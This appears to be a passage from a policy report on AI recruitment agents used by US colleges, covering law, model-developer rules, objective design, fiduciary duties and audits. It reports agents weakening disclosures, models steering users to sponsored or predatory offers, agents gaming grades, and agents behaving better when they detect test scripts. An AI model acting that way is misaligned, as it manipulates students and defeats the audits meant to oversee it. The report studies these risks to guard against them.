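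Public data on colleges has had a mixed effect. In 2015 the federal College Scorecard began to show what each college's former students earned, along with its costs and graduation rate. In *Student Responsiveness to Earnings Data in the College Scorecard*, Hurwitz and Smith (2018) looked at where students then sent their SAT scores, a common step in applying. Colleges with 10 percent higher reported earnings received about 2.4 percent more scores. Students showed no detectable response to the cost or graduation figures. The response to earnings was strongest among students with better access to information, such as those at well-resourced schools.

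An agent could reach students who never look at the Scorecard, explain that a loan isn't a discount, and add up four years of costs. That would probably help a family more than another table on a website. But the college would have to want its agent to do this even when the answers made it look expensive.

### Why an enrollment target weakens a notice

An agent rewarded for enrollment has a reason to weaken any notice that lowers enrollment, and it can do so without lying or leaving the notice out. Suppose a college tests the same sentence about the agent's purpose on three groups of 1,000 students. If the sentence appears before the conversation, 200 students enroll. If it appears halfway through, 230 enroll, and if it appears after the student has booked a visit, 250 enroll. A rule that only requires the sentence to appear would permit all three timings, and an agent that learned from enrollment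 results would settle on the last one.

Timing also mattered in the sales calls. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the bot's identity later reduced the damage to sales, and they present this as a useful strategy for companies. An agent could also rush through the disclosure, bury it in a long message or follow it immediately with a warm personal question. The evidence that recruitment agents would do this is indirect, since no published account describes one altering a notice.

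A college could have its website or phone system deliver the notice in fixed words so that the agent can't change it. In the British experiment on persuasive intent, the chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adjust its arguments in response. A college would also have to withhold this information from a working recruitment agent. Otherwise the agent could learn to argue harder with students who had read the notice.

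Competition between colleges weakens price disclosure even where no agent is involved. If one college prints a net price of $36,000 and its rival describes the same offer as costing $10,500, the honest college will lose students. Many aid officers would probably prefer clear award letters, but each college has a reason to wait until its rivals have to send them too.

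## Which rules already limit what a recruitment agent may do?

Since 1992, colleges that take part in federal student aid have had to agree not to pay recruiters by the number of students they enroll. This is the American rule that most directly addresses a recruiter's conflict of interest, but Congress wrote it for people and companies that work for money, and an AI agent can pursue enrollment without being paid. Broader laws on false statements, phone calls, data and discrimination also apply to agents, but they leave gaps.

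### The ban on paying for enrollments

The Higher Education Act bars colleges from paying commissions, bonuses or similar rewards based even indirectly on success in enrolling students or obtaining aid for them. This applies to payments to any person or entity that recruits or admits students or decides on their aid. The regulation that applies the ban, 34 CFR 668.14(b)(22), adds that pay may not depend "in any part" on such success, as Northern Michigan University's *NMU's Compliance Database* summarizes it. The ban does not cover recruiting students who live abroad and can't get American federal aid, so companies that recruit them may work on commission.

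Congress acted after a 1990 Senate investigation led by Sam Nunn. Recruiters had competed for cash and other rewards by contacting and enrolling students, according to *Incentive Compensation*, a briefing from the higher-education policy institute PNPI. In 2002 the Department of Education listed types of payment it would accept. These included some payments for web-based recruitment, which might have protected AI vendors today, but the department withdrew the list in rules that took effect in July 2011.

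One of the withdrawn exceptions had let colleges pay recruiters for students who finished a program or a year of study. The U.S. Department of Education's *Program Integrity Issues* (2013) explains that colleges had used it to reward enrollment indirectly. A court found the department's reasons for banning graduation-based pay inadequate, and the department dropped that ban in 2015. Cooley's *ED Issues New Incentive Compensation Guidance* reports that colleges may again reward recruiters for students who complete their programs, but not for success in enrolling minority students.

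The largest remaining exception comes from a letter the department sent to colleges in March 2011. Under the letter, paying a company a share of tuition generally counts as paying for enrollments, but it is allowed if the company sells a bundle of services, such as recruitment, course technology and student support. Recruitment must not be the only or main service the college pays for, according to *Third‑Party Recruiters and the Incentive Compensation Ban* (2026) by Thompson Coburn, a law firm that advises colleges. WICHE's *Incentive Compensation* states that the company may not give its own recruiters incentive pay either.

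At least 550 colleges worked with companies that run online programs in July 2021, and many of these companies rely on the exception. Student Defense (2023), an advocacy group, cites figures showing that most received between 41 and 60 percent of each student's tuition. If tuition is $20,000 and the company's share is 50 percent, it gets $10,000 for each additional student, whatever the contract calls the payment. Student Defense argues that this contradicts the statute's ban on indirect incentives. When reports in November 2024 suggested that the department would withdraw the letter, the American Council on Education (ACE, 2024) asked for time to let existing contracts run out, because those contracts cover much more than recruitment.

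The letter remained in effect, and the Justice Department relied on it in a case it settled in February 2026. Study Across the Pond, a Massachusetts company, had recruited Americans for British universities in return for a share of their tuition. The government alleged that the company had done this for at least 28 universities and created sham records to hide the arrangement. The company and its co-founder agreed to pay $1.3 million, of which the whistleblower received $240,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Student Recruiting Firm and Co-Founder to Pay $1.3M*. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

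The letter's status became less certain on December 3, 2026, when the Department of Education rescinded 118 guidance documents. Knott (2026), in *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*, mentions documents on transgender students, race in admissions and diversity, but does not say whether the 2011 letter was among the 118. Colleges that share tuition with a vendor can look for the letter in the public archive the department opened that day. The statutory ban remains in force.

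### Paying an AI vendor

A vendor that charges $1,000 for every American student its agent enrolls would almost certainly break the ban, because the vendor is an entity engaged in recruiting and its fee depends on enrolling students. It doesn't matter that software makes the calls. Charging per application or campus visit would be risky too, since the regulation treats any contact with a prospective student, including scheduling a visit, as part of securing enrollment.

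Now suppose the vendor charges a flat $80,000 a year and tunes the agent to maximize enrollment. The vendor earns the same whether 500 students enroll or 600. Each enrollment raises the agent's score, but a score is not a payment, and the agent is not a person or entity that can receive one. The arrangement therefore appears to fall outside the ban. This is an inference from the ban's wording, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it.

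| What the college pays for | Likely position under the ban |
| --- | --- |
| $1,000 to the vendor per enrolled student | Prohibited |
| A share of tuition for recruitment alone | Prohibited |
| A share of tuition for a bundle of services, mostly not recruitment | Permitted by the 2011 letter, if it still stands |
| $1,000 to the vendor per graduate | Probably permitted since 2015 |
| A flat fee for an agent tuned to maximize enrollment | Apparently outside the ban |
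| The same flat fee, plus a bonus to the recruitment manager for each enrollment | Prohibited |

A vendor paid a flat fee can still have an incentive to enroll students. Belmont University said its decision to renew with CollegeVine would depend partly on how many students paid a deposit and enrolled. Renewing at the same price is probably ordinary purchasing, but a price that rose with the previous year's enrollment would look much more like a commission.

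The Justice Department describes the ban's purpose as protecting students from recruitment that serves the recruiter's financial interest instead of their educational needs. An agent on a flat fee has no such interest, but tuning it to raise enrollment can produce the same pressure. The ban has never stopped colleges from wanting more students or asking salaried recruiters to find them. But a salaried recruiter who gains nothing from one more enrollment can tell a student that another college looks better, while tuning an agent only on enrollment discourages that advice because it lowers the agent's score.

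### False statements and pressure

Federal rules on misrepresentation apply no matter how a college pays its recruiters. They prohibit false, erroneous or misleading statements about programs, charges or graduates' job prospects, including statements by contractors that recruit for the college. The U.S. Department of Education can penalize a college for a "substantial" misrepresentation, which is one that a person has relied on, or could reasonably be expected to rely on, to their detriment. In a January 2025 letter, the department added that misleading students about which company provides a service can also count as misrepresentation (U.S. Department of Education, 2025).

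Even an agent's unintentional mistakes can therefore create legal trouble. If it tells Ana that a scholarship lasts four years when it lasts one, the college can't simply blame the vendor. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defense from Air Canada and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger misinformed by its website chatbot about a bereavement fare. *Student Assistance General Provisions* (2019), a draft of the American rules, also makes clear that a college remains just as responsible for federal aid work when it hires a contractor to do it.

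A separate federal rule prohibits colleges and their recruiting contractors from pressuring students to enroll or borrow immediately, including by falsely claiming that they will otherwise lose their place. Colleges and contractors also may not discourage students from consulting family or an adviser, exploit students' lack of knowledge to pressure them, or repeatedly contact students who have asked the college to stop. eCFR's *Aggressive and Deceptive Recruitment Tactics or Conduct* still listed the rule in August 2026, though that doesn't show how actively the department enforces it.

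These rules would cover an agent that invents a deadline, but they do not generally require an agent to mention a cheaper college. An agent that neglects unlikely applicants may never make a false statement.

### Calls and student data

In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers calls that use AI-generated voices, which includes those made by recruitment agents. Callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice to call their cell phone. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, so a thousand unlawful calls could cost a college or its vendor at least $500,000.

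Sales calls by businesses usually need written consent, while nonprofit callers face looser requirements. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal trial courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the act. The FCC's ruling also concerns voices, so it does little to limit an agent that writes texts. None of these rules stops an agent from making persuasive calls to a student who has ticked a consent box on a college-search site.

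FERPA, the student-records law, leaves a larger gap because it protects only people who attend or have attended an institution. Ana's high school must protect its records about her, but FERPA does not cover what she tells a college's agent before she enrolls there. If she mentions that she has no other offers, FERPA does not stop the college from using the remark to set her aid. The college's published privacy policy or state law might, though state privacy laws often exempt public and nonprofit institutions.

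FAFSA data has stronger protection because federal law largely limits colleges to using it for financial aid applications, awards and administration. That purpose includes setting the college's own grants, so yield models that set aid amounts can use the data. Using a family's reported income to choose a sales pitch is probably not allowed, although the limit could be hard to enforce if one system handles both recruitment and aid.

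### Discrimination without intent

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits racial discrimination by colleges that receive federal money. For decades, the Department of Education's rules also covered policies that unintentionally harmed one racial group disproportionately without a good educational reason. The department rescinded that standard in July 2026 and will now treat such policies as discriminatory only if they discriminate intentionally, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private plaintiffs from suing over unintentional effects under Title VI.

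This matters for models that learn from applicants' price sensitivity because, as in Brookings' example, they could steer aid away from Black applicants. A college that included race in its model's inputs to produce that result would still be discriminating intentionally. If the model produced the same awards from grades, addresses and income, the department would no longer object solely because of the racial difference in aid.

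The department has also withdrawn a guidance document on AI bias, according to *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026). The document concerned instruction, but it might have helped colleges find such problems. The underlying laws remain in force. Disability law, for example, still requires colleges to communicate effectively with disabled students, so a college whose agent works only by voice would need to offer deaf applicants an equivalent.

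### Loan limits and the earnings test

Federal loan rules affect recruitment by limiting how much a family can borrow to cover a funding gap. Under a 2025 law, parents who first borrow after July 1, 2026 can generally take out no more than $20,000 a year and $65,000 in total in federal Parent PLUS loans for each student.

The family in the first section has a net price of $36,000. After the student's own $5,500 federal loan, $30,500 remains. Parents could once have borrowed all of it, but new borrowers now have to find at least $10,500 elsewhere in the first year. Those who borrow the maximum for three years can borrow only $5,000 in the fourth. A college that relies on parents' borrowing will therefore lose some students, offer more aid, or steer families to private lenders.

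An agent with outdated information could badly mislead families. For example, continuing students can keep the older limits for a time, and in September 2026 the department changed how colleges calculate that time. Colleges must now use the credits a student has completed, not the time enrolled, according to the *Federal Higher Education Update* (2026) from AACOM, the association of osteopathic medical colleges.

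The same law ties programs' access to federal loans to what their graduates earn. A program fails if its graduates' median earnings are lower than those of a comparison group, which for most undergraduate programs is working adults aged 25 to 34 with only a high-school diploma. The college must warn students after one failed year, and the program loses access to federal Direct Loans after two failures in three years, according to University of Michigan's *CAI Policy Insights*. The department published the final rule on July 1, 2026, but most of it takes effect a year later. In *Trump Administration Title IV Regulations*, NAICU expects full implementation by July 2027.

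Unlike yield, the test gives colleges a reason to care about what happens to students years after a recruiting call. But the standard is low for a four-year degree. The test also counts only graduates, so a student who enrolls on bad advice and drops out doesn't affect the result, even if they leave with debt.

### State and European laws on automated decisions

American state laws on automated decisions focus on systems that make important decisions about people. Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first broad one, covered decisions that significantly affect access to education or its cost, so it could cover a model that sets financial aid. It much less clearly covered an agent that only persuades students to apply. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025 after businesses objected.

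California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions about education, and the main duties start in January 2027. The rules exclude advertising, and the underlying privacy law covers for-profit businesses, so they would not apply to most recruitment by public and nonprofit colleges. New York's pending ban on personalized pricing could apply more directly to aid offers, if the governor signs it and courts treat a scholarship as part of a price.

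The EU AI Act also separates recruitment from admission. It lists as high-risk those AI systems meant to determine access or admission to educational institutions, or to assign people to them. The list also mentions "recruitment", but under employment, where it means hiring workers. On a plain reading, an agent is high-risk if it scores applicants or decides whom to admit, but not if it only answers questions and encourages applications.

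Some uses fall between these two. An agent that chooses who receives a direct admission offer is deciding on admission, even if the vendor describes it differently. A system that sets financial aid is harder to classify, because the award may in practice determine whether a poor student can attend. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document their systems and allow for human oversight, but these duties now begin on December 2, 2027.

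One part of the Act already applies to systems at every risk level. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits people's vulnerability because of age, disability or economic situation, to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition might cover an agent that tricked a poor 17-year-old into heavy debt, but probably not one that oversold a mediocre program.

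### What model developers let a college instruct

Many vendors build their products on another company's AI model, so that company's rules can matter as much as the law. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. A business that deploys Claude may restrict its topics, give it a persona and have it withhold information for legitimate business reasons, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive them or manipulate them through false urgency or emotional exploitation.

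OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also lets businesses customize an assistant within limits they cannot override. By default, the assistant should not lie or deliberately omit information that would materially change the user's understanding. This default is weaker than Anthropic's because explicit instructions can override parts of it, for example to create a fictional character. OpenAI's separate usage policies partly compensate by prohibiting customers from using its models to manipulate or deceive people.

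The table shows how these documents would apply to instructions a college might give. Neither company has published a ruling on college recruitment, so the entries are inferences from the general rules.

| Instruction to the agent | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Discuss only our programs." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Don't bring up cheaper colleges." | Probably allowed, but the agent should admit to a student who asks that it can't discuss them | Probably allowed, unless the omission would seriously mislead the student |
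| "Say only three places are left." (There are 200.) | Forbidden | Forbidden by the usage policies |
| "Find out if the student has other offers, and tell the aid office." | Unclear if lawful; worse if the agent hides the purpose | Unclear; same concern |

OpenAI's usage policies also forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions about education without human review. A college that let an agent built on an OpenAI model set aid awards on its own could therefore break its contract even where no law applied.

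These rules offer real protection against lying, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely or never lied in the 2026 customer-service tests. But a vendor can pick a different model or train one further on its own results, and a student on the phone can't tell whether it has. Colleges are most likely to give the second instruction in the table, and both companies' rules seem to permit it.

### The profession's code

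College admissions had its own rules long before AI. The code of ethics of NACAC, the admissions association, asked members to be truthful and to put students' interests first. It also limited competition in three ways. Colleges could not offer special incentives, such as better housing or extra aid, to students who applied under early decision. They could not recruit students who had committed to another college after May 1, the usual deadline. And they could not invite the previous year's applicants to transfer unless the students asked first.

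The Justice Department saw these limits as agreements among competitors that deprived students of better offers. Under pressure from the department's investigation, NACAC's members voted to remove them in September 2019, and the department secured a court settlement that kept NACAC from bringing them back. In 2020 NACAC replaced its mandatory code with a voluntary guide. In 2025 it added a section asking colleges to use AI transparently, fairly and with respect for students' dignity, but colleges face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

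The department had a good point about price. A student who has paid a deposit at one college can gain a lot if another offers $5,000 more. But the old rule also gave students some relief from recruiting once they had decided. Georgia State's assistant stopped texting students who said they planned to enroll elsewhere, but an agent tuned for enrollment might keep texting them all summer, and the profession can no longer forbid it. Even an agreement among colleges not to tune agents for enrollment could raise antitrust questions, because it would restrict how they compete for students. A legislature could impose the same limit without raising those questions.

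## What should a recruitment agent aim at, and how could that be checked?

A college that stops tuning its agent for enrollment must choose another aim for it. The six possible aims below require different data and create different temptations.

| Objective | What counts as success | Data needed | When the result is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrollment within fixed limits | More students, with certain actions and outcomes ruled out | Enrollment, aid and conversation records | By the fall |
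| Weighted sum | Enrollment and revenue, minus a penalty for unmet need | The same, plus family finances | By the fall |
| Number of graduates | Recruits who earn a degree | Degree records, including transfers | After four to six years |
| Graduation rate | The share of recruits who earn a degree | The same | After four to six years |
| Gain over the next-best option | The total benefit to the students who enroll | Prices and outcomes, both here and wherever each student would otherwise have gone | After ten years or more, if it includes earnings |
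| Honest advice, with no enrollment reward | Accurate and complete answers, whatever the student decides | Graded conversations | Within days |

The smallest change is to add limits to an enrollment target. A college might forbid its agent to invent deadlines, or to recruit anyone whose unmet need would exceed $10,000 a year. The college already has the data for this, and the target would still protect its budget. But the agent would have as much reason as before to press students in ways the college hadn't thought to forbid, such as never mentioning a cheaper option. A ceiling on unmet need can also hurt poor students, because a college can meet it more cheaply by avoiding them than by giving them more aid.

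A weighted sum forces the college to state its priorities:

score = w₁ × enrollment + w₂ × net tuition revenue − w₃ × average unmet need

Staff can then debate the weights openly. Small changes to the weights can matter a lot. In the University of Memphis simulation, average unmet need rose by about $1,430 when its weight was 0.5 and fell by about $290 when its weight was 0.6, with the other weights unchanged. An administrator who wants a particular plan could adjust the weights until that plan ranks first.

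### Trying the objectives on 100 students

In the earlier invented example, 60 of 100 students would gain $20,000 each by enrolling and 40 would lose $30,000 each. Suppose that if all 100 enrolled, 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second would graduate.

Suppose also that 20 of the 60 who would gain are risky for the college because only half of them would graduate, compared with 95 percent of the other 40. Enrolling is still worth an average of $20,000 to each of the 20. The college could give balanced advice to everyone else and discourage these 20 from coming.

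| | Balanced advice | Pressure | Risky students discouraged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students who enroll | 52 | 78 | 36 |
| Expected graduates | 39.6 | 50.4 | 31.6 |
| Graduation rate | 76% | 65% | 88% |
| Total benefit to students | $840,000 | $360,000 | $520,000 |

Counting graduates still rewards pressure. Of the 24 students who enroll under pressure and are worse off for it, about seven graduate and raise the count, while the other 17 or so don't lower it. The graduation rate correctly ranks balanced advice above pressure, but it ranks discouraging the risky students above both, although this deprives 16 people of a place that would have benefited them. Only the students' total gain over their next-best options ranks balanced advice first.

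The weighted sum could favor pressure or count against it, depending on the weights. If the students who would gain by enrolling have $9,000 of unmet need each and those who would lose have $21,000, pressure raises the average from about $9,900 to $12,700 and brings in 26 more students. Even if it ignored revenue, the college would choose pressure unless it considered a $1,000 rise in average unmet need worse than losing about nine students.

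### What happened when states paid for graduates

At least 32 American states already use performance-based funding, which ties part of a college's state money to results such as degrees awarded, according to the Education Commission of the States. That part averages 7.9 percent of operating funds, and research has found that these policies have little or no effect on results.

Some colleges found easier ways to earn performance funding. Imlay reports in *Policy Brief Highlights Consequences of Performance-based Higher Education Funding* that a short certificate earns a college as much of this funding as a two-year associate degree in all but three states. In several states, certificates increased sharply at the expense of two-year degrees, which lead to better pay, according to Campus Technology's *Performance Funding Has Unintended Consequences* (2018). Some states then changed their funding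 formulas. A recruitment agent rewarded for the number of students who graduate could similarly steer students toward the shortest or easiest program.

Others became more selective. The Community College Research Center's *Under Pressure From New Performance Funding Policies, State Universities Raise Admissions Standards* (2014) describes this change at universities in Ohio, Tennessee and Indiana that had traditionally been open to most applicants. A college with limited places gets more graduates by filling them with students who are likely to finish, so even a target that simply counts graduates can work against students who are less likely to. InformEdStates, a research group, reports that paying colleges extra for graduates from disadvantaged groups is not enough to raise these groups' enrollment.

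These colleges were responding to public funding, and no one has published a similar test with recruitment agents. But administrators found the loopholes without software.

### Estimating the gain over the next-best option

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a student at the college they turned down. Economists try to estimate it by comparing similar students who made different choices. A college's value-added is the difference it makes to its students' results, compared with what they would have achieved elsewhere.

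Mountjoy and Hickman (2021), in *The Returns to College(s)*, used Texas records that follow public high-school graduates from 1999 to 2008 through applications, admissions, degrees and earnings. They compared students whom the same set of public universities had admitted but who enrolled at different ones. In simplified form, the model is

Yᵢ = V(c) + P(s) + eᵢ

where Yᵢ is student i's result, such as a degree or annual earnings, V(c) is the effect of the college the student first attends, P(s) is the average potential of students admitted to the set of colleges s, and eᵢ is everything else. If universities A and B both admit a group of students, P(s) is the same for all of them, and any average difference between those who chose A and those who chose B goes to V.

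This comparison works only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Mountjoy and Hickman checked this by predicting each student's results from their school records. Predicted results differed greatly between universities, but the differences nearly disappeared among students who had been admitted to the same set of universities. Adding test scores and other personal details to the model then changed the estimates very little.

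A university one standard deviation better than average in value-added raised the chance of a bachelor's degree by 3.7 percentage points and earnings around age 28 by about $1,300 a year. Simple comparisons of graduation rates and earnings were often misleading. The correlation between a university's graduation rate and its value-added on graduation was 0.5, and the equivalent correlation for earnings was only 0.2. An agent that quotes the average salary of a college's graduates therefore tells students very little about how much the college would raise their own earnings.

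The gain to a student also depends on price. The private college in the first section's example costs $48,000 more over four years than the public alternative. If it raised earnings by $1,300 a year, the student would need about 37 years to recover the difference, even without interest. The estimates cover only 30 public universities in one state, so the private college may raise earnings by more, but its agent would have to show that it does.

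This method leaves out students whom only one university admitted, because there is nobody to compare them with. They may be the students with the fewest alternatives. The method also can't estimate the gain from attending college at all, which may be much larger or smaller than the gain from attending one university instead of another. Mountjoy (2022), in *Community Colleges and Upward Mobility*, found that two-year colleges significantly benefited students who would not otherwise have attended college and harmed those they diverted from four-year colleges. An average effect across both groups would hide these differences.

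A college could also game a measure of how much students gain over their next-best option. If its agent recorded "no other offers" whenever a student didn't mention any, the college would appear to be enrolling people who otherwise had no college place. If the measure relied on earnings, the agent could push reluctant students into engineering. Because of these risks and the long wait for results, the measure seems better suited to an outside audit every few years than to an agent's daily score.

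### Rewarding honest advice

A college could grade an agent's advice immediately by scoring each conversation on whether the facts were right, whether the agent gave the full price when cost came up, and whether it completed the task the student asked about. The agent would get the same score even if the student then chose another college.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, offers a similar standard for sales agents. A good reply respects the buyer's firm constraints, names the best fit, answers the actual objection, suits the buyer's urgency, and proposes only steps the agent can carry out. If nothing fits, it recommends buying nothing.

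Tannenbaum also gave a small AI model five invented product choices, once with instructions to act as a general assistant and once as a responsible salesperson. The model proposed a next step in all five cases as a salesperson and in two as an assistant, but made a clearly correct choice in only three cases in each role. Some replies also contained offers the model had no basis for. Five cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and Tannenbaum works for a company with an interest in AI sales, but the result shows why a college should grade the fit and accuracy of an agent's advice separately from how often it proposes a next step.

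An agent could game these grades by burying the important fact in a long list of warnings, or by refusing to give an opinion when the student needs one. Student satisfaction would be a poor substitute for careful grading, since people often like advice that matches what they already think.

A college can also reintroduce the enrollment target without noticing. Suppose a vendor writes ten versions of an honest agent, and the college keeps whichever enrolls the most students. None of the versions is rewarded for enrollment, but the college has still selected for it. To avoid this, the college has to choose a version based on the quality of its advice, and only then find out how many students enrolled.

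### Whom the agent serves

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which its goals also fit those of society. An agent that fills a class by pressuring students may be directly aligned with the college. Making it follow the college's instructions more reliably would then make things worse for students.

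One answer is to give the agent's operators a duty of loyalty to the student. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies running long-term AI assistants can owe their users fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor, like those a trustee owes a beneficiary. Lange's reasons are that the company controls things that matter greatly to users, that users come to rely on it and can't easily protect themselves, and that the assistant's design invites them to believe it acts in their interest.

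Lange holds that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it harms nobody. A trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own venture has done wrong even if the investment pays off, because the client could not rely on the trustee's judgment. By this standard, a college wouldn't have to wait for evidence that students had lost money before acting. It should eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from affecting the agent's behavior. If it can do neither, it should stop using the agent for advice.

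Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, turn such duties into a design procedure. Designers first understand the setting, then identify the people the system serves, work out their best interests, and build the system to be loyal and careful. Identifying whom a recruitment agent serves is difficult because the college pays for the agent and the student takes its advice.

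Recruiters probably should not all be fiduciaries. Someone who openly works for a college has not promised to put the student first, and an agent fully loyal to the student would have to recommend a rival college whenever it was better, which few colleges would pay for. Lange also limits the argument to extended relationships in which the user comes to rely on the system, so it may not apply to an agent that answers one question about parking. But it could plausibly apply to an agent that offers to help a student decide and then stays in touch for months.

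A recruitment agent could instead be held to a seller's duty of honesty, which is less demanding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its job, instead of simply satisfying one person's preferences. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the linguistics of cooperative conversation and American advertising rules to derive standards for an AI that sells. Such an AI should not make unsupported claims, hide prices or flaws, push a product until the buyer gives in, or recommend something harmful. Under these standards, a recruitment agent could argue for its college but would have to give the four-year price and say when a scholarship ends.

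A college could also separate advice from pricing by having one agent talk to students and another system set aid, without access to what students told the agent. This resembles Lange's proposal to separate the teams responsible for engagement from those whose decisions affect users. It would make it safer for a student to admit having no other offers, though the college could still estimate price sensitivity from a FAFSA or an address. One drawback is that a student who told the agent that a parent had lost a job would have to report it separately to the aid office, unless the student could choose to let the agent share it.

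Honest selling combined with this separation seems realistic for most colleges. Any agent that presents itself as an adviser should meet the stricter standard of loyalty, because students will reasonably trust it more than they would a brochure.

### Students' own AI advisers

An AI that no college runs may give students advice that better serves their interests. Teenagers use chatbots to find colleges and build comparison lists, and a quarter have ongoing chats about their search, according to Education Week (2026). EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 18 percent of surveyed students said they had dropped a college from consideration because of information from AI search results. Those decisions were good for the students if the information was correct.

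General chatbots can have conflicts of interest too. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants whose instructions suggested favoring certain airlines. Eighteen of them recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. On average, the models made this recommendation 64 percent of the time to users whose messages implied a privileged background and 49 percent of the time to those whose messages implied a disadvantaged one. When the sponsor was a harmful service, such as a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it in 71 percent of cases. These models are about a year old or older, and newer ones may behave differently. But OpenAI has begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT, so the conflict is now real, and colleges and private lenders would be obvious advertisers.

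Students can defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a short request to the user's prompt removed the preference for sponsored products, except harmful ones, in all twelve models tested. A student could ask for a table of every offer, with the four-year price, grants, loans and renewal conditions in separate columns. The table would be only as accurate as the information the chatbot could find.

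Colleges may also change what they write to suit these advisers. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents selling data tools wrote descriptions for AI agents that were choosing what to buy. Competition alone led sellers to claim more than their own evidence supported, and the amount of exaggeration differed about tenfold between models given the same instructions. If a student's AI compares colleges by reading their websites, colleges will have a similar reason to exaggerate.

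Sellers can also take back some of what AI assistants save buyers. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which half the customers received an AI assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra. The assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day when sellers could not change their behavior. When sellers could respond, they raised the basic rate and cut fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that $8.70 came from making sure the customer rented a car at all, which resembles helping a student finish an aid form.

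Customers without assistants paid only about 40 cents a day more, an increase that could be due to chance. Students without AI advisers may fare worse than those customers did. The simulated sellers charged everyone the same posted rates and couldn't tell who had an assistant, but colleges set aid student by student and could learn to recognize those who compare offers carefully. They could then give those students larger discounts than the rest.

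### If other colleges keep pushing

In the 100-student example, a college that stops using pressure enrolls 26 fewer students. At $20,000 of net tuition each, it loses $520,000 in the first year. Few tuition-dependent colleges could accept that loss for long, even if their staff strongly disliked pressuring people.

Competition makes the choice harder. Suppose two similar colleges each enroll 500 students when both give balanced advice, and either could win 50 from the other by pressuring students. Each college then enrolls 50 more by applying pressure, whatever the other does. It gets 550 instead of 500 if its rival holds back, and 500 instead of 450 if its rival also applies pressure. If both do it, both still enroll 500, but students no longer get balanced advice. El and Zou warn of this kind of race to the bottom and note that most of the harm falls on the public.

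Honest colleges may have some advantage in attracting students. More than half of the students in EAB's survey said they would react badly to messages they thought an AI had written, so many pushy texts could put them off. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a company-affiliated field experiment, used filters and instructions to keep two AI sales agents from using false scarcity, invented discounts and similar tactics. According to Tannenbaum, the agent trained on commercial conversations still converted more visitors than the general-purpose one. So a seller can improve its results within such limits, but the experiment can't show how much the limits reduced conversions, because neither agent could break them.

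A college acting alone can therefore give up some kinds of pressure, especially lies that would damage its reputation. A shared rule is more promising for tactics that work without students noticing. A state could require all its public colleges to stop rewarding agents for enrollment, which would at least protect them from one another. Private colleges and colleges in other states could still use such rewards to compete for the same students.

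### Checking what the agent causes

A college can measure an agent's effect by randomly choosing some prospective students whom the agent will not contact. This group is called a holdout. The college should then find out where everyone went, including those who enrolled elsewhere. Here is what it might find with invented numbers:

| In the fall | 10,000 contacted | 10,000 held out | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
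| At this college | 1,200 | 1,000 | +200 |
| At another four-year college | 4,880 | 5,000 | −120 |
| At a two-year college | 970 | 1,000 | −30 |
| Not enrolled anywhere | 2,950 | 3,000 | −50 |

An enrollment report would show that the agent recruited 200 students. The full table suggests that most of them would otherwise have gone to another four-year college and only about 50 would not have gone to college at all. The college can then ask whether it serves these students better than their alternatives would have. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute on free community college similarly argues that researchers can predict a policy's effects from the share of students it diverts, without waiting years for the students' results.

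However, even 20,000 students are too few to settle this. The gain of 200 has a margin of error of about 90, so the college could be fairly sure that the agent raised enrollment. But the margin is about 140 for other four-year colleges and 130 for students not enrolled anywhere, so both of those differences could be due to chance. If ten similar colleges pooled their results, the margins would shrink to roughly 40 per 10,000 students. Vendors with hundreds of clients are in the best position to organize the pooling.

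Some staff will object to withholding help from students at random. A college can avoid this by giving the holdout group its usual service from human counselors, or by comparing two versions of the agent that it considers equally acceptable. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study of real admissions at a selective American university. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which of two equally accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. The models often disagreed, but no applicant got a score from a model known to be worse.

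### Checking what the agent says and leaves out

Holdouts measure average effects, so they can miss an agent that treats a small group badly. Scripted test students can help find such cases. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and user background, changing details that hinted at the user's means. A college could script four students with the same grades and interests. Two would be rich and two poor, and one of each pair would have a cheaper offer elsewhere while the other had no other offer. All four would ask the same questions, and auditors would compare the prices, deadlines and advice each student got.

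Some scripts should describe a student who would clearly be better off elsewhere. An agent that never tells such a student so has failed, even if everything it says is true. The college needs about 300 conversations per script to be nearly certain of catching misbehavior that occurs in 2 percent of them. An agent that recognizes the scripts could behave better in the test than with real students, so auditors should also read real conversations.

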